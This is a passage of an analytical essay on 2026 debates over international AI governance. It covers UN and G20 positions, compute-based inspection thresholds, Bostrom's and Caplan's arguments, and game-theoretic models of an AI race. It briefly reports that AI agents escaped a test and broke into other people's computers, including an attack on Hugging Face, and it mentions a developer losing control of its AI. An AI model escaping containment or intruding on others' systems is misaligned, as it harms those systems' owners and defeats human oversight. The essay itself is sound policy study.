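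Finland and Norway initiated the call for mandatory testing that 22 leaders and ministers had issued two days earlier. The leaders and ministers wanted binding government oversight of the most advanced models instead of self-regulation by companies, according to Garekar (2026) in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

Singapore had joined that call. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that countries should also explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He thought an international institution might be necessary to set common technical standards, and cited the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as examples. He did not want a pause and said it was too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common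 legal framework.

A framework convention sets out principles, creates a forum for negotiation, and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. The 1992 climate convention, for example, led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. A critic could see this as a way to expand international regulation step by step, starting with a text vague enough for everyone to sign. But each later agreement bound only the countries that joined it. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice.

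### What Washington refused and what it accepted

The American government rejected all of this both before and after the Hugging Face attack. On 25 June it presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said there that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN or in China's WAICO. He said more than 20 countries supported the American initiative, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

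At the Security Council in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure. He warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in effect a warning about mission creep. He also said that the United States wanted its allies to share in the benefits of its technology. This opposition to global governance therefore has a commercial side, since American companies lead the industry and would sell much of that technology.

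China's position is harder to classify. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes it as a call for shared global governance. But China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also used his speech to attack countries that form technological cliques and seek "digital hegemony". He urged governments to promote open-source models, which Chinese companies specialise in.

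In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) thought that the administration and its allies were alone in wanting faster development without rules from governments. That seems slightly overstated, since Landau's count of more than 20 supporters is about the same as the number of signatories to the Finnish and Norwegian call. But Landau's supporters signed up before the July attack, and some may have changed their minds since.

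The United States had more success in the G20, a group of large economies whose presidency it held in 2026. Before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and safety. Altman attended the meeting, so he probably knew the US position when he addressed the Security Council three weeks later.

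The ministers agreed on a joint statement on 2 September that warned against excessively strict rules for new technologies, according to RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists the statement's six themes, which include "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and standards for AI but not a promise to avoid creating new bodies. G20 statements are not binding, but Stan points out that governments cite them when making domestic policy. An international forum can therefore influence national law in favour of less regulation as well as more.

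The administration did accept some controls at home. On 29 September, a week after Trump's speech against a "globalist scheme", he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

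Yandle's model may fit this accord better than it fits anything at the UN. The six companies can easily afford auditors, but if the standards later become a condition for government contracts or insurance, smaller companies will have to meet rules written with the largest ones in mind. This is only a possibility, since the commitments are still voluntary.

The United States and China also reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. Two governments can warn each other about accidents without creating an organisation, much as Washington and Moscow did with their Cold War hotline. Such a deal avoids the secretariat that would worry a public-choice critic, but other countries have no say in it.

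G20 leaders next meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among its themes. The summit is unlikely to produce a new regulator. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that Washington had stripped down the agenda and that officials saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump to meet Xi Jinping. Britain takes over the G20 in 2027, and Miliband has promised to put control of AI at the centre of its discussions and to seek a single set of global standards.

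### Whether the alarm produced power

The critics are right that people are trying to turn alarm about AI into international authority. Miliband, Barrot and Balakrishnan said openly that new rules were needed because of the danger, and Balakrishnan was prepared to create new institutions. But as of early December, no worldwide body has gained the right to bind an objecting state, inspect a developer or punish anyone.

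In 2001, the Security Council adopted its anti-terrorism law 17 days after the September 11 attacks, working from an American draft. About two months after the Hugging Face attack, the Council only heard speeches. The main reason for the difference is probably that nobody died in the 2026 incidents. But the United States, which has a veto, was also opposed this time. This fits Kreuder-Sonnen's view that an authority leap needs the consent of the most powerful members.

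It is too early to call the episode a failure of the AI premise, because states took two years after SARS to rewrite the health regulations and less than three months have passed since the September meetings. Critics can also say, as before, that the real emergency has yet to come. A fair test would set its conditions now. If a worldwide body gains compulsory inspection or binding powers within about two years of a seriously damaging AI incident, that would strongly support the premise. If several such incidents pass and governments still offer only panels and dialogues, the premise's defenders will need to explain why AI is different from terrorism or SARS.

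The few controls that emerged in the United States came from its own government. Trump told the General Assembly that his Justice Department would watch AI closely, and the White House now sets deadlines for the companies' auditors. Higgs's ratchet theory was about national governments, so a libertarian who shares his concerns has at least as much reason to watch Washington as to watch the UN. The accord may also make an international body less likely, because it lets the administration say it is already dealing with the problem.

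The American position could change quickly. If an AI system caused a disaster in the United States, the government that now blocks international rules might want them, at least for other countries. The United States has a permanent seat on the Security Council and is home to most of the leading AI companies. The critics' forecast therefore depends much more on what a future American president wants than on what anyone at the UN wants.

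### When a self-interested warning is true

A warning can be true even if somebody gains from it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits on them, and it stood to profit from selling substitutes. The damage was still real. Governments agreed on limits the following year, and the ozone layer has been slowly recovering. Yandle's Baptists could likewise have been right about alcohol even though bootleggers profited from restrictions on its sale.

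Some people with a stake in AI governance discouraged alarm. UN AI experts warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about the risks, The Straits Times reported. If experts always exaggerated danger to gain power, as Koppl's formula implies, people connected with the UN would have had little reason to ask for calmer language. Delangue similarly told the Security Council that talking about AI as if it were human, and borrowing images from science fiction, could frighten the public and should not drive decisions. At the same meeting, however, Barrot compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

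A person can reject frightening language about AI and still want strict rules, as Delangue did. He asked for compulsory disclosure because AI agents had attacked his company. The two 2026 break-ins are better evidence than any forecast, because investigators can examine logs and affected systems without relying on a company's account of its own motives. But they show only that agents can escape a test and enter other people's computers, and do not come close to showing that AI could endanger humanity.

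Bengio, Altman and Amodei all requested some form of shared incident reporting, which would give outsiders more evidence of this kind. Critics of expert power have reason to want it, since it would make inflated threats easier to expose, but they also have reason to be careful about who runs it. Whoever decides what counts as an incident can make the danger look larger or smaller, and an official alert can trigger commitments that governments made long before, as happened with swine flu. Publishing the reports in full and letting rival institutes classify them would leave less to one organisation's judgment, though some details of a successful attack would have to stay secret until companies had fixed the weakness.

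## Whether controlling AI worldwide requires surveillance or a world government

If dangerous AI became easy to build, even officials who didn't want power might need a great deal of it. This is the other half of the AI premise, that the technology itself would lead a regulator towards total control. Thierer warned that enforcing a ban might require watching laboratories everywhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who takes the dangers of technology more seriously than Thierer does, has worked out the conditions under which such control would be needed.

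### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented once it has been drawn.

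Bostrom's main example changes one fact about nuclear physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

In Bostrom's thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons, Szilard could not have kept the discovery secret, because persuading colleagues to stop publishing would have meant telling them why. If the government had closed physics departments, some of the students sent home would have guessed the reason. After the loss of a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informants, raided homes and executed people on the spot for possessing banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic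 scenario, and in the pessimistic one law and order breaks down entirely.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and no one can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

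He argues that if the hypothesis is true, the only general protection is extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

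Bostrom does not say that governments should build this, and he gives no verdict on whether the benefits of such powers would outweigh the harm. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also shares some of the critics' fears. If a bad ideology took over a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Officials might also gradually stop serving the public interest.

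But Bostrom doubts that governments could safely wait for proof, because a monitoring system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. He suggests that building one in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, because governments might otherwise build a worse one in a panic. Someone persuaded by Higgs would answer that governments could then expand the existing system in the next panic. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who similarly warns that such a system would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

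Whether controlling AI requires mass surveillance depends largely on who could build a dangerous system. Bostrom separates technologies that let small groups cause mass destruction from those that tempt a few powerful actors to take terrible risks. He puts a race to build superintelligent AI in the second group, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. An agreement among a few governments and companies might address that danger if they could verify compliance, whereas watching ordinary citizens would not. But if a small group could build such a system with equipment it already owned, AI would be much more like Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made of glass and a battery, and the case for watching everybody would apply.

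### Caplan on a world without rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could be worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent, as he explains in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour and control almost every part of life, and in the twentieth century they killed more than 100 million civilians. Yet the main ones did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after new leaders succeeded Stalin and Mao.

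Caplan argues that these new leaders changed course largely because freer countries existed. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea has done, but it then stagnates and may become weak enough for other countries to overthrow it. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would see no evidence of a better way to live.

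Rival states also give people somewhere to go, so governments that want to keep their population and capital have a reason to treat people well. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet".

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. These figures imply that he thought the chance of a single world state was at most one in five. He admits that the estimates involve guesswork, and he had few cases to learn from, but they show that he mainly fears the disappearance of independent states.

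An AI inspectorate would leave separate states in place, with their own police, courts and borders. Caplan worried that a global environmental agency might have to run much of its members' economic policy to do its job, and might then gradually grow into a political union. An agency with authority over every use of AI could conceivably do the same, but one limited to the largest training runs would have much less authority to expand from.

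His point about outside examples applies even to a narrow treaty. If every country obeys the same limit on AI, no country shows what happens without it, so a mistaken limit could last a long time.

Caplan concedes that a small risk of totalitarianism would be worth taking if only drastic measures could save humanity. He and Bostrom therefore differ more about how serious the dangers are than about principle. They also disagree about what happens if nobody controls AI. In a 2006 article that Caplan cites, Bostrom suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI could use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping a monopoly long enough to do that. If Bostrom is right, having no AI treaty could also lead to a world government.

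The best-known public version of this worry comes from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. In a 2024 interview, the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, he discussed both the fear of Armageddon and the danger of a one-world government. A year later he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that people who talk about existential risks should also consider "another type of a bad singularity", a single totalitarian world state (d'Ancona, *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*). He expects the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ in biblical prophecy, to take over the world by stoking fear of such risks, including those from AI. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes him describing the method as "you talk about Armageddon nonstop".

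Fortune (2026) points out that treating AI safety researchers as followers of an apocalyptic figure turns a policy disagreement into a cosmic one. It also makes the claim harder to test. Without the theology, Thiel's argument is close to Caplan's scenario, in which exaggerated fears of doom become the reason for a world government, but it does not explain how talk of doom would lead to binding power. Politicians and company heads talked a great deal about catastrophe in 2026, but no worldwide body gained the right to inspect anyone. Readers can ask what Thiel gains from his argument, just as they can ask what Altman gains from alarm, since Palantir sells governments software for analysing large amounts of data about people.

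### How inspectors would check a limit

Most proposals to limit AI are based on the number of operations that chips perform while training a model. The total depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. The H100, the leading AI chip of 2022, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, according to *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI. At 40 per cent of that speed, about 15,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days.

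A treaty could require owners to register every large cluster of chips, and officials could compare the register with chip makers' sales records. Developers would report any planned training run above a set amount of computation. Inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips and check how operators had used them. For example, 100,000 H100s could complete about 25 runs of 10^26 operations in a year. An operator that reported only two would have to show how it used the chips the rest of the time, such as to answer users' questions. Inspectors could check this without reading the questions, although the records might reveal trade secrets.

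In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 99 large AI data centres, some still under construction. Together they had 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment, and the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.2. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December that its list covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. If the remaining computing is in sites of similar size, the world has about 215 such sites, with a range of 125 to 330.

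The true number of sites is probably higher because, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the list generally leaves out American sites planned for less than about 100 megawatts. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the equivalent of 15,000 H100s would need only about 12 megawatts. A limit of 10^26 operations would therefore affect at least a few hundred sites, and perhaps more than 1,000 if inspectors had to visit every site capable of a run that large. That would still be manageable. In their chapter on biotechnology in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba noted that the IAEA already inspected more than 1,000 nuclear facilities.

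Finding the largest AI data centres does not require spying on citizens. Epoch AI, which has no legal power to enter a building, uses satellite images, building permits and company statements, and looks for rows of cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations. But a satellite image does not show who is using the chips or for what, and some of Amazon's data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Registration and inspection would have to fill those gaps.

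MIRI's draft treaty would go much further and cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Two standard servers hold that many, and a university department or a small company might own them. Inspectors enforcing this rule would have to enter many ordinary workplaces.

### The falling threshold

These estimates assume today's training methods, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^23 after five years, a reduction by a factor of 243 (3^5). A developer would need about 60 H100s for 100 days, instead of 15,000. A regulator that wanted to keep that capability out of reach would have to lower the threshold every year and inspect smaller and smaller clusters.

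*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that algorithms improved threefold a year, but inferred this from the falling price of using models rather than the cost of training them. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows what each rate would mean if it lasted five years.

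| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after five years | Equipment needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^26 | 15,000 H100s for 100 days |
| Twofold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3 × 10^24 | 460 H100s for 100 days |
| Threefold (illustration) | 4 × 10^23 | 60 H100s for 100 days |
| Tenfold (best guess) | 10^21 | One H100 for 15 days |
| Fiftyfold (high end) | 3 × 10^17 | One H100 for seven minutes |

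The last row is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to extend a high rate over five years. Epoch AI reviewed published estimates ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, most of which leave out the later stages of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the least computing any model has needed to reach a given capability, and estimates a rate between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how it averages the results. But even at twofold a year, a training run that now needs a large data centre would fit into a fairly small one within five years.

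Small developers, such as a group with 60 chips, may benefit less than these averages suggest, because some improvements work best at large scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about six times as efficient in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

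Much of the remaining progress comes from better training data, some of which larger models produce. An early example was DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and used 3 per cent of the computing. Small developers can copy a large model this way only after someone has trained it.

A cap on the largest runs might therefore slow the fall in the threshold as well. Developers would have fewer new large models to imitate, and researchers would find it harder to discover methods that work well only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. Someone who could test it only on small runs might never learn its value. Nobody knows how much a cap would slow progress, because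 nobody has tried one.

The growing number of large models, however, would push a threshold up. The first known model above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. A regulator interested only in the most advanced models would raise its threshold to avoid too much paperwork, a step that Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* suggested might be necessary. The critics' argument applies instead to a regulator that aims to keep a particular ability, such as designing a deadly virus, out of everyone's hands.

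### Whether the replies withstand it

One reply is that most AI computing will remain in a few places. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued for five years, the largest would be about 380 times as powerful as today's, and its owner would be far ahead of anyone with 60 chips. For dangers that only the most capable AI could pose, inspectors could therefore keep watching just the biggest sites.

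Concentration gives much less protection against a fixed danger. If a model can help someone design a virus, larger models do not make it harmless, although they might help to develop a vaccine. A strict cap also weakens the reply, because it stops the leaders from moving ahead while better methods let others catch up. Once a developer publishes a finished model, anyone can copy it without training anything, so a limit on training no longer helps.

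Defenders can also say that a limit only needs to delay dangerous models. The length of the delay depends on the smallest cluster that inspectors can reliably find. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today and inspectors find every cluster of more than 1,000 H100s. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, then after about 2.4 years a cluster small enough to escape detection could train that model in 100 days. If it falls tenfold a year, the delay would be 1.2 years. If inspectors could find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, the delay would be 6.2 years at the slower rate and three years at the faster one.

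Stricter inspection therefore gains time but becomes increasingly intrusive. Lowering the threshold from 1,000 chips to 16 adds less than four years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one, and it sends inspectors into far more buildings. MIRI's draft tries to gain more time by also banning some research into better methods. The ban would slow the fall in the computing power needed, but it would require officials to police ideas as well as machines, which is much closer to what libertarians fear.

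The extra years help most if people use them to build defences. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies so that protective ones arrive first. Nouri and Chyba point out that companies fight computer viruses by continually updating antivirus software, while the police pursue the worst offenders, and nobody tries to inspect every computer. If better vaccines and more secure software made an AI model much less dangerous, the limit on it could end.

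Some campaigners, however, want a prohibition rather than a delay, including Andrea Miotti (2026) in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Even a limit intended to be temporary would be hard to lift if the defences were late, because more people would by then be able to build the dangerous system, and officials could truthfully say that ending the limit had become riskier. The limit would then persist, and its inspections would spread, even if no official sought a larger budget.

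Decades of nuclear inspection under weapons treaties have not produced a world state, which offers a different kind of reassurance, but the ingredients of a nuclear bomb remain scarce and hard to make. Biology is a better comparison for AI because the cost of sequencing has fallen quickly. Nouri and Chyba report that the first draft of the human genome cost about $300 million, and that six years later a company hoped to sequence a whole genome for $100,000. That would be a nearly fourfold fall in cost each year, a little faster than the illustrative rate for AI.

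Governments did not respond to this spread of biotechnology with total surveillance. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspectors. Negotiations on how to verify compliance began in 1991 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States withdrew its support. It argued that the proposed measures would not detect cheating and would put national security and business secrets at risk. If AI follows the same course, a falling threshold will probably lead to a treaty that nobody can enforce. That counts against both the critics' prediction of total control and the hope that a limit would keep working.

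Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would support measures it would now reject. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention does not disprove this, because it includes no disaster on that scale. The anthrax attacks of 2001, for example, killed five people.

Governments have much less intrusive options than Bostrom's freedom tag. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. Similarly, companies that rent out AI chips could check the identity of anyone who wants a large number of them. This would burden only those customers, but it would stop working once a few privately owned chips were enough to build dangerous AI.

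At that point national police would probably do most of the searching, because an international agency would not have the staff. Bostrom observes that states' ability to monitor their own citizens is growing much faster than global governance. Surveillance without a world government is therefore easier to foresee than surveillance with one.

Bostrom's argument for supranational authority is that if one person with the right equipment could kill billions, a country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, and other countries would have grounds to compel it. He notes that this would not necessarily require an international organisation, since in theory a single dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

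## The case for international coordination

Defenders of international coordination think a shared body would be better than the dominant superpower Bostrom imagined, which could control AI without giving the rest of the world any say. They dispute the comparison premise, that such a body leaves people worse off than they would be without it. They argue that governments find it hard to restrain one another without a third party, and that an international agency would be at least as accountable as the companies and governments that would otherwise decide.

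### Standards and promises

The powers an international body needs depend on the problem it has to solve. In a coordination problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, everyone gains by following the same rule and nobody gains by departing from it. In a cooperation problem, each party does best by breaking the rule while the others keep it. In *The WHO*, the Cambridge international lawyer Benvenisti (2020) gives the example of a shared lake, which one country might pollute while the others pay to treat their sewage. Benvenisti argues that coordination seldom needs monitoring or enforcement and that cooperation needs both.

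AI presents both coordination and cooperation problems. If every country reports AI incidents in the same format, all of them can use one another's reports, and none gains by inventing its own format. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on strategic dilemmas, classes standard-setting as a coordination game and races for greater capability as a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of a cooperation problem. Coordination can still involve rivalry. The United States and China might both gain from sharing a single safety test while each prefers its own. They would have to bargain over which test to use, but once they agreed, neither would have much reason to cheat.

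A body that only coordinates does not need inspectors or fines, so critics of supranational power have little to fear from it beyond the indirect influence of its standards. The case for a stronger body depends on how hard the cooperation problem is. Benvenisti thinks cooperation is easier when it concerns a single issue, when the parties deal with one another often, and when they are equally vulnerable. Global health meets none of these conditions, which is why he thinks WHO needs more intrusive powers than it has. A limit on the largest AI training runs would concern one issue, and inspectors could check it every few months. But the countries are not equally placed, because the leading country would give up more by stopping.

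### A racing game

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between two governments, each of which either pauses or advances its AI programme until the next review. Each government would most like to advance while the other pauses. Its second choice is for both to pause, and its third is for both to advance. The worst outcome is to pause while the other advances. The table gives illustrative numbers that fit this ranking.

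| | B pauses | B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 8 each | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| A advances | A gets 10, B gets 0 | 3 each |

A does better by advancing, whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if B pauses, and 3 instead of 0 if B advances. B reasons the same way, so both advance and get 3, although each would get 8 if both paused. A promise to pause doesn't change this, because each would still gain by breaking it.

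*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result with a different argument. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Suppose the multiple is one and both countries start at 100. Each has a security of zero, and that doesn't change if both advance to 120. But if one country stays at 100 to work on safety while its rival advances to 120, its security falls to minus 20. If safety work slows progress, both governments will therefore cut it to the minimum.

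Inspection can change the result. Suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching a cheating government in time for its rival to resume its own programme, which leaves the cheat with 3 instead of 10. Cheating is then worth an average of 3p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 7p. This is less than the 8 from keeping the agreement if p is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The next table shows how the required detection rate varies with the assumptions.

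| Situation | Detection rate needed to deter cheating |
| --- | --- |
| Basic game | 29% |
| A caught cheat also pays a penalty worth 2 | 22% |
| Undetected cheating is worth 50, not 10 | 89% |
| Undetected cheating is worth 50, with the penalty of 2 | 86% |
| Inspectors find the cheat late, when its lead is already worth 7 | 67% |
| Inspectors find the cheat late, when its lead is worth 8 or more | No rate is high enough |
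| False alarms end the agreement a fifth of the time when both comply | 43% |

In the basic game, inspectors only have to report what they find. Each government is deterred by the prospect that its rival will start again, which the rival can do without an order from an international official. The game therefore supports the case for an inspectorate much more clearly than the case for an agency that could command governments.

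Inspection fails when cheating could bring lasting dominance, because inspectors would have to catch nearly every cheater and ordinary penalties would make little difference. It also fails when cheating is discovered too late. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification can make an agreement more stable if it stops a defector from building a large lead. Early and frequent inspections may therefore matter more than severe punishments.

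A government may also refuse to join. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that a country will accept the burdens of verification, including the secrets it gives away, only if they don't exceed its gain from cooperation. In the paper's example, cooperation is worth 8 and racing is worth 3, so the gain is 5. A government that expects to win the race might value racing at 7, which would reduce the gain to 1, and one that valued racing above 8 would not want an agreement. This may partly explain why the United States, whose companies lead the industry, has shown less interest than Finland or Norway.

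*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the ranking. If the winner might lose control of its own AI, winning could be worth less than a joint pause. If winning is worth 6 instead of 10, for example, each government prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to advance only if the other advances. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. With these numbers, a government should pause if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will. Inspectors would then mainly reassure each side, and penalties would hardly matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But the governments would have to believe in the danger, because two governments that both expect to control their AI are still in the original game, even if they are wrong.

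Public-choice theory suggests a further difficulty, because a price cartel is also a prisoner's dilemma. Two firms both profit from a high price, but each gains by secretly undercutting the other, so a good system for catching cheats strengthens the cartel at customers' expense. Solving the governments' dilemma therefore helps the public only if the public shares their interests. Vaubel suspected that governments often cooperate to escape comparison with one another. Inspections that enforce a safety limit could also protect established companies from new ones. Telling cooperation from collusion requires knowing who gains and loses outside the agreement, which the two governments' payoffs don't include.

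### Whether an international body can be democratic

Even if two governments need an inspectorate, it may have no right to give orders to anyone else. The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that international bodies could ever be democratic. In *On Democracy* (1998), he described a dilemma for democracies of every size. Citizens have more chance to take part in a small unit, but a large one can deal with more of the problems that matter to them.

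Dahl thought citizens had great difficulty controlling their country's foreign policy. For them to have even that much control over an international body, it would need well-informed voters, public debate that held their attention, candidates who competed for office, and representatives who could control its officials. It would probably also need a common identity, so that the losing side accepted its decisions, and he thought the supporting political culture might take generations to develop. No voting system could give every citizen equal weight and also keep small countries from being steadily outvoted. If each country has one vote, a citizen of a country of one million people counts about 1,400 times as much as a citizen of China.

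In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), Dahl concluded that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He expected heads of government, diplomats, officials and business leaders to make its decisions by bargaining among themselves. The economist James Tobin found Dahl's pessimism convincing in *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*.

Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, replied that Dahl and others were comparing international bodies with an ideal that no country meets. Dahl's own book supports this point. It cites a study of more than 1,100 town meetings in Vermont, perhaps the nearest thing to direct democracy in the United States, where on average 19 per cent of eligible voters attended and 7 per cent spoke. National democracies also leave many decisions to unelected people, using experts to approve medicines,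 courts to protect minorities, and independent bodies to resist powerful interest groups. Moravcsik argues that an international organisation that performs about as well as these accepted national institutions deserves the benefit of the doubt.

Few voters could judge an international AI inspectorate's tests for themselves, and the same is true of a drug regulator's. The comparison is weaker when something goes wrong, because a parliament can change the law that governs its drug regulator but can't rewrite a treaty alone. The comparison also won't persuade libertarians who object to independent regulators at home.

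Moravcsik answered the libertarian fear of a European "superstate" by listing the limits on the European Union's power in 2004. Its revenue could not exceed about 1.3 per cent of members' GDP. It had no army or police, had about one-fortieth the staff of the comparable civilian part of the US federal government, and relied on national officials to carry out nearly all its rules. Ordinary laws needed between 70 and 100 per cent of governments' weighted votes. He did not expect any of this to change soon.

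Some of what Moravcsik listed has changed. Governments now need a smaller majority to pass most laws, the Troika supervised national budgets during the euro crisis, and the Commission itself enforces the AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models. His list is a good guide to what keeps an organisation from becoming a superstate, but it was less reliable as a forecast. He also cautioned against assuming that other organisations would do as well as the EU.

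### Using international rules against special interests

Some defenders go further and say that international bodies can improve democracy at home. In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2009) base their argument on a well-known problem in public choice. A steel tariff can bring a few companies large profits while costing each consumer only a few dollars, so only the companies lobby. In the United States, members of Congress traded support for each other's tariffs until rates reached a record high in 1930.

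A 1934 law let the US president negotiate mutual tariff cuts with other countries. This gave American exporters a reason to oppose tariffs at home, because lowering them could open markets abroad. The WTO and its predecessor strengthened this arrangement by giving countries common rules and, eventually, an effective way to settle disputes. Countries brought fewer than 12 complaints a year under the predecessor and more than 33 a year in the WTO's first eight years.

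Keohane and his co-authors did not discuss AI, but their argument extends to it fairly easily. A few companies gain a great deal from releasing a model early, while the risk of an accident is spread thinly across everyone. A government that had accepted an international testing rule could tell those companies that it had no choice, and that their foreign rivals faced the same rule. Vaubel condemned this kind of blame-shifting, but many voters might welcome it here.

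Keohane and colleagues concede that special interests can also collude with international bodies. They accept that an elite body that repeatedly overrode the informed and fairly represented will of the people would at best be "benign technocracy". But they think public pressure can often correct such failures. For example, WTO rules on drug patents helped keep AIDS medicines out of reach in poor countries. Governments relaxed those rules in 2001 after a public outcry.

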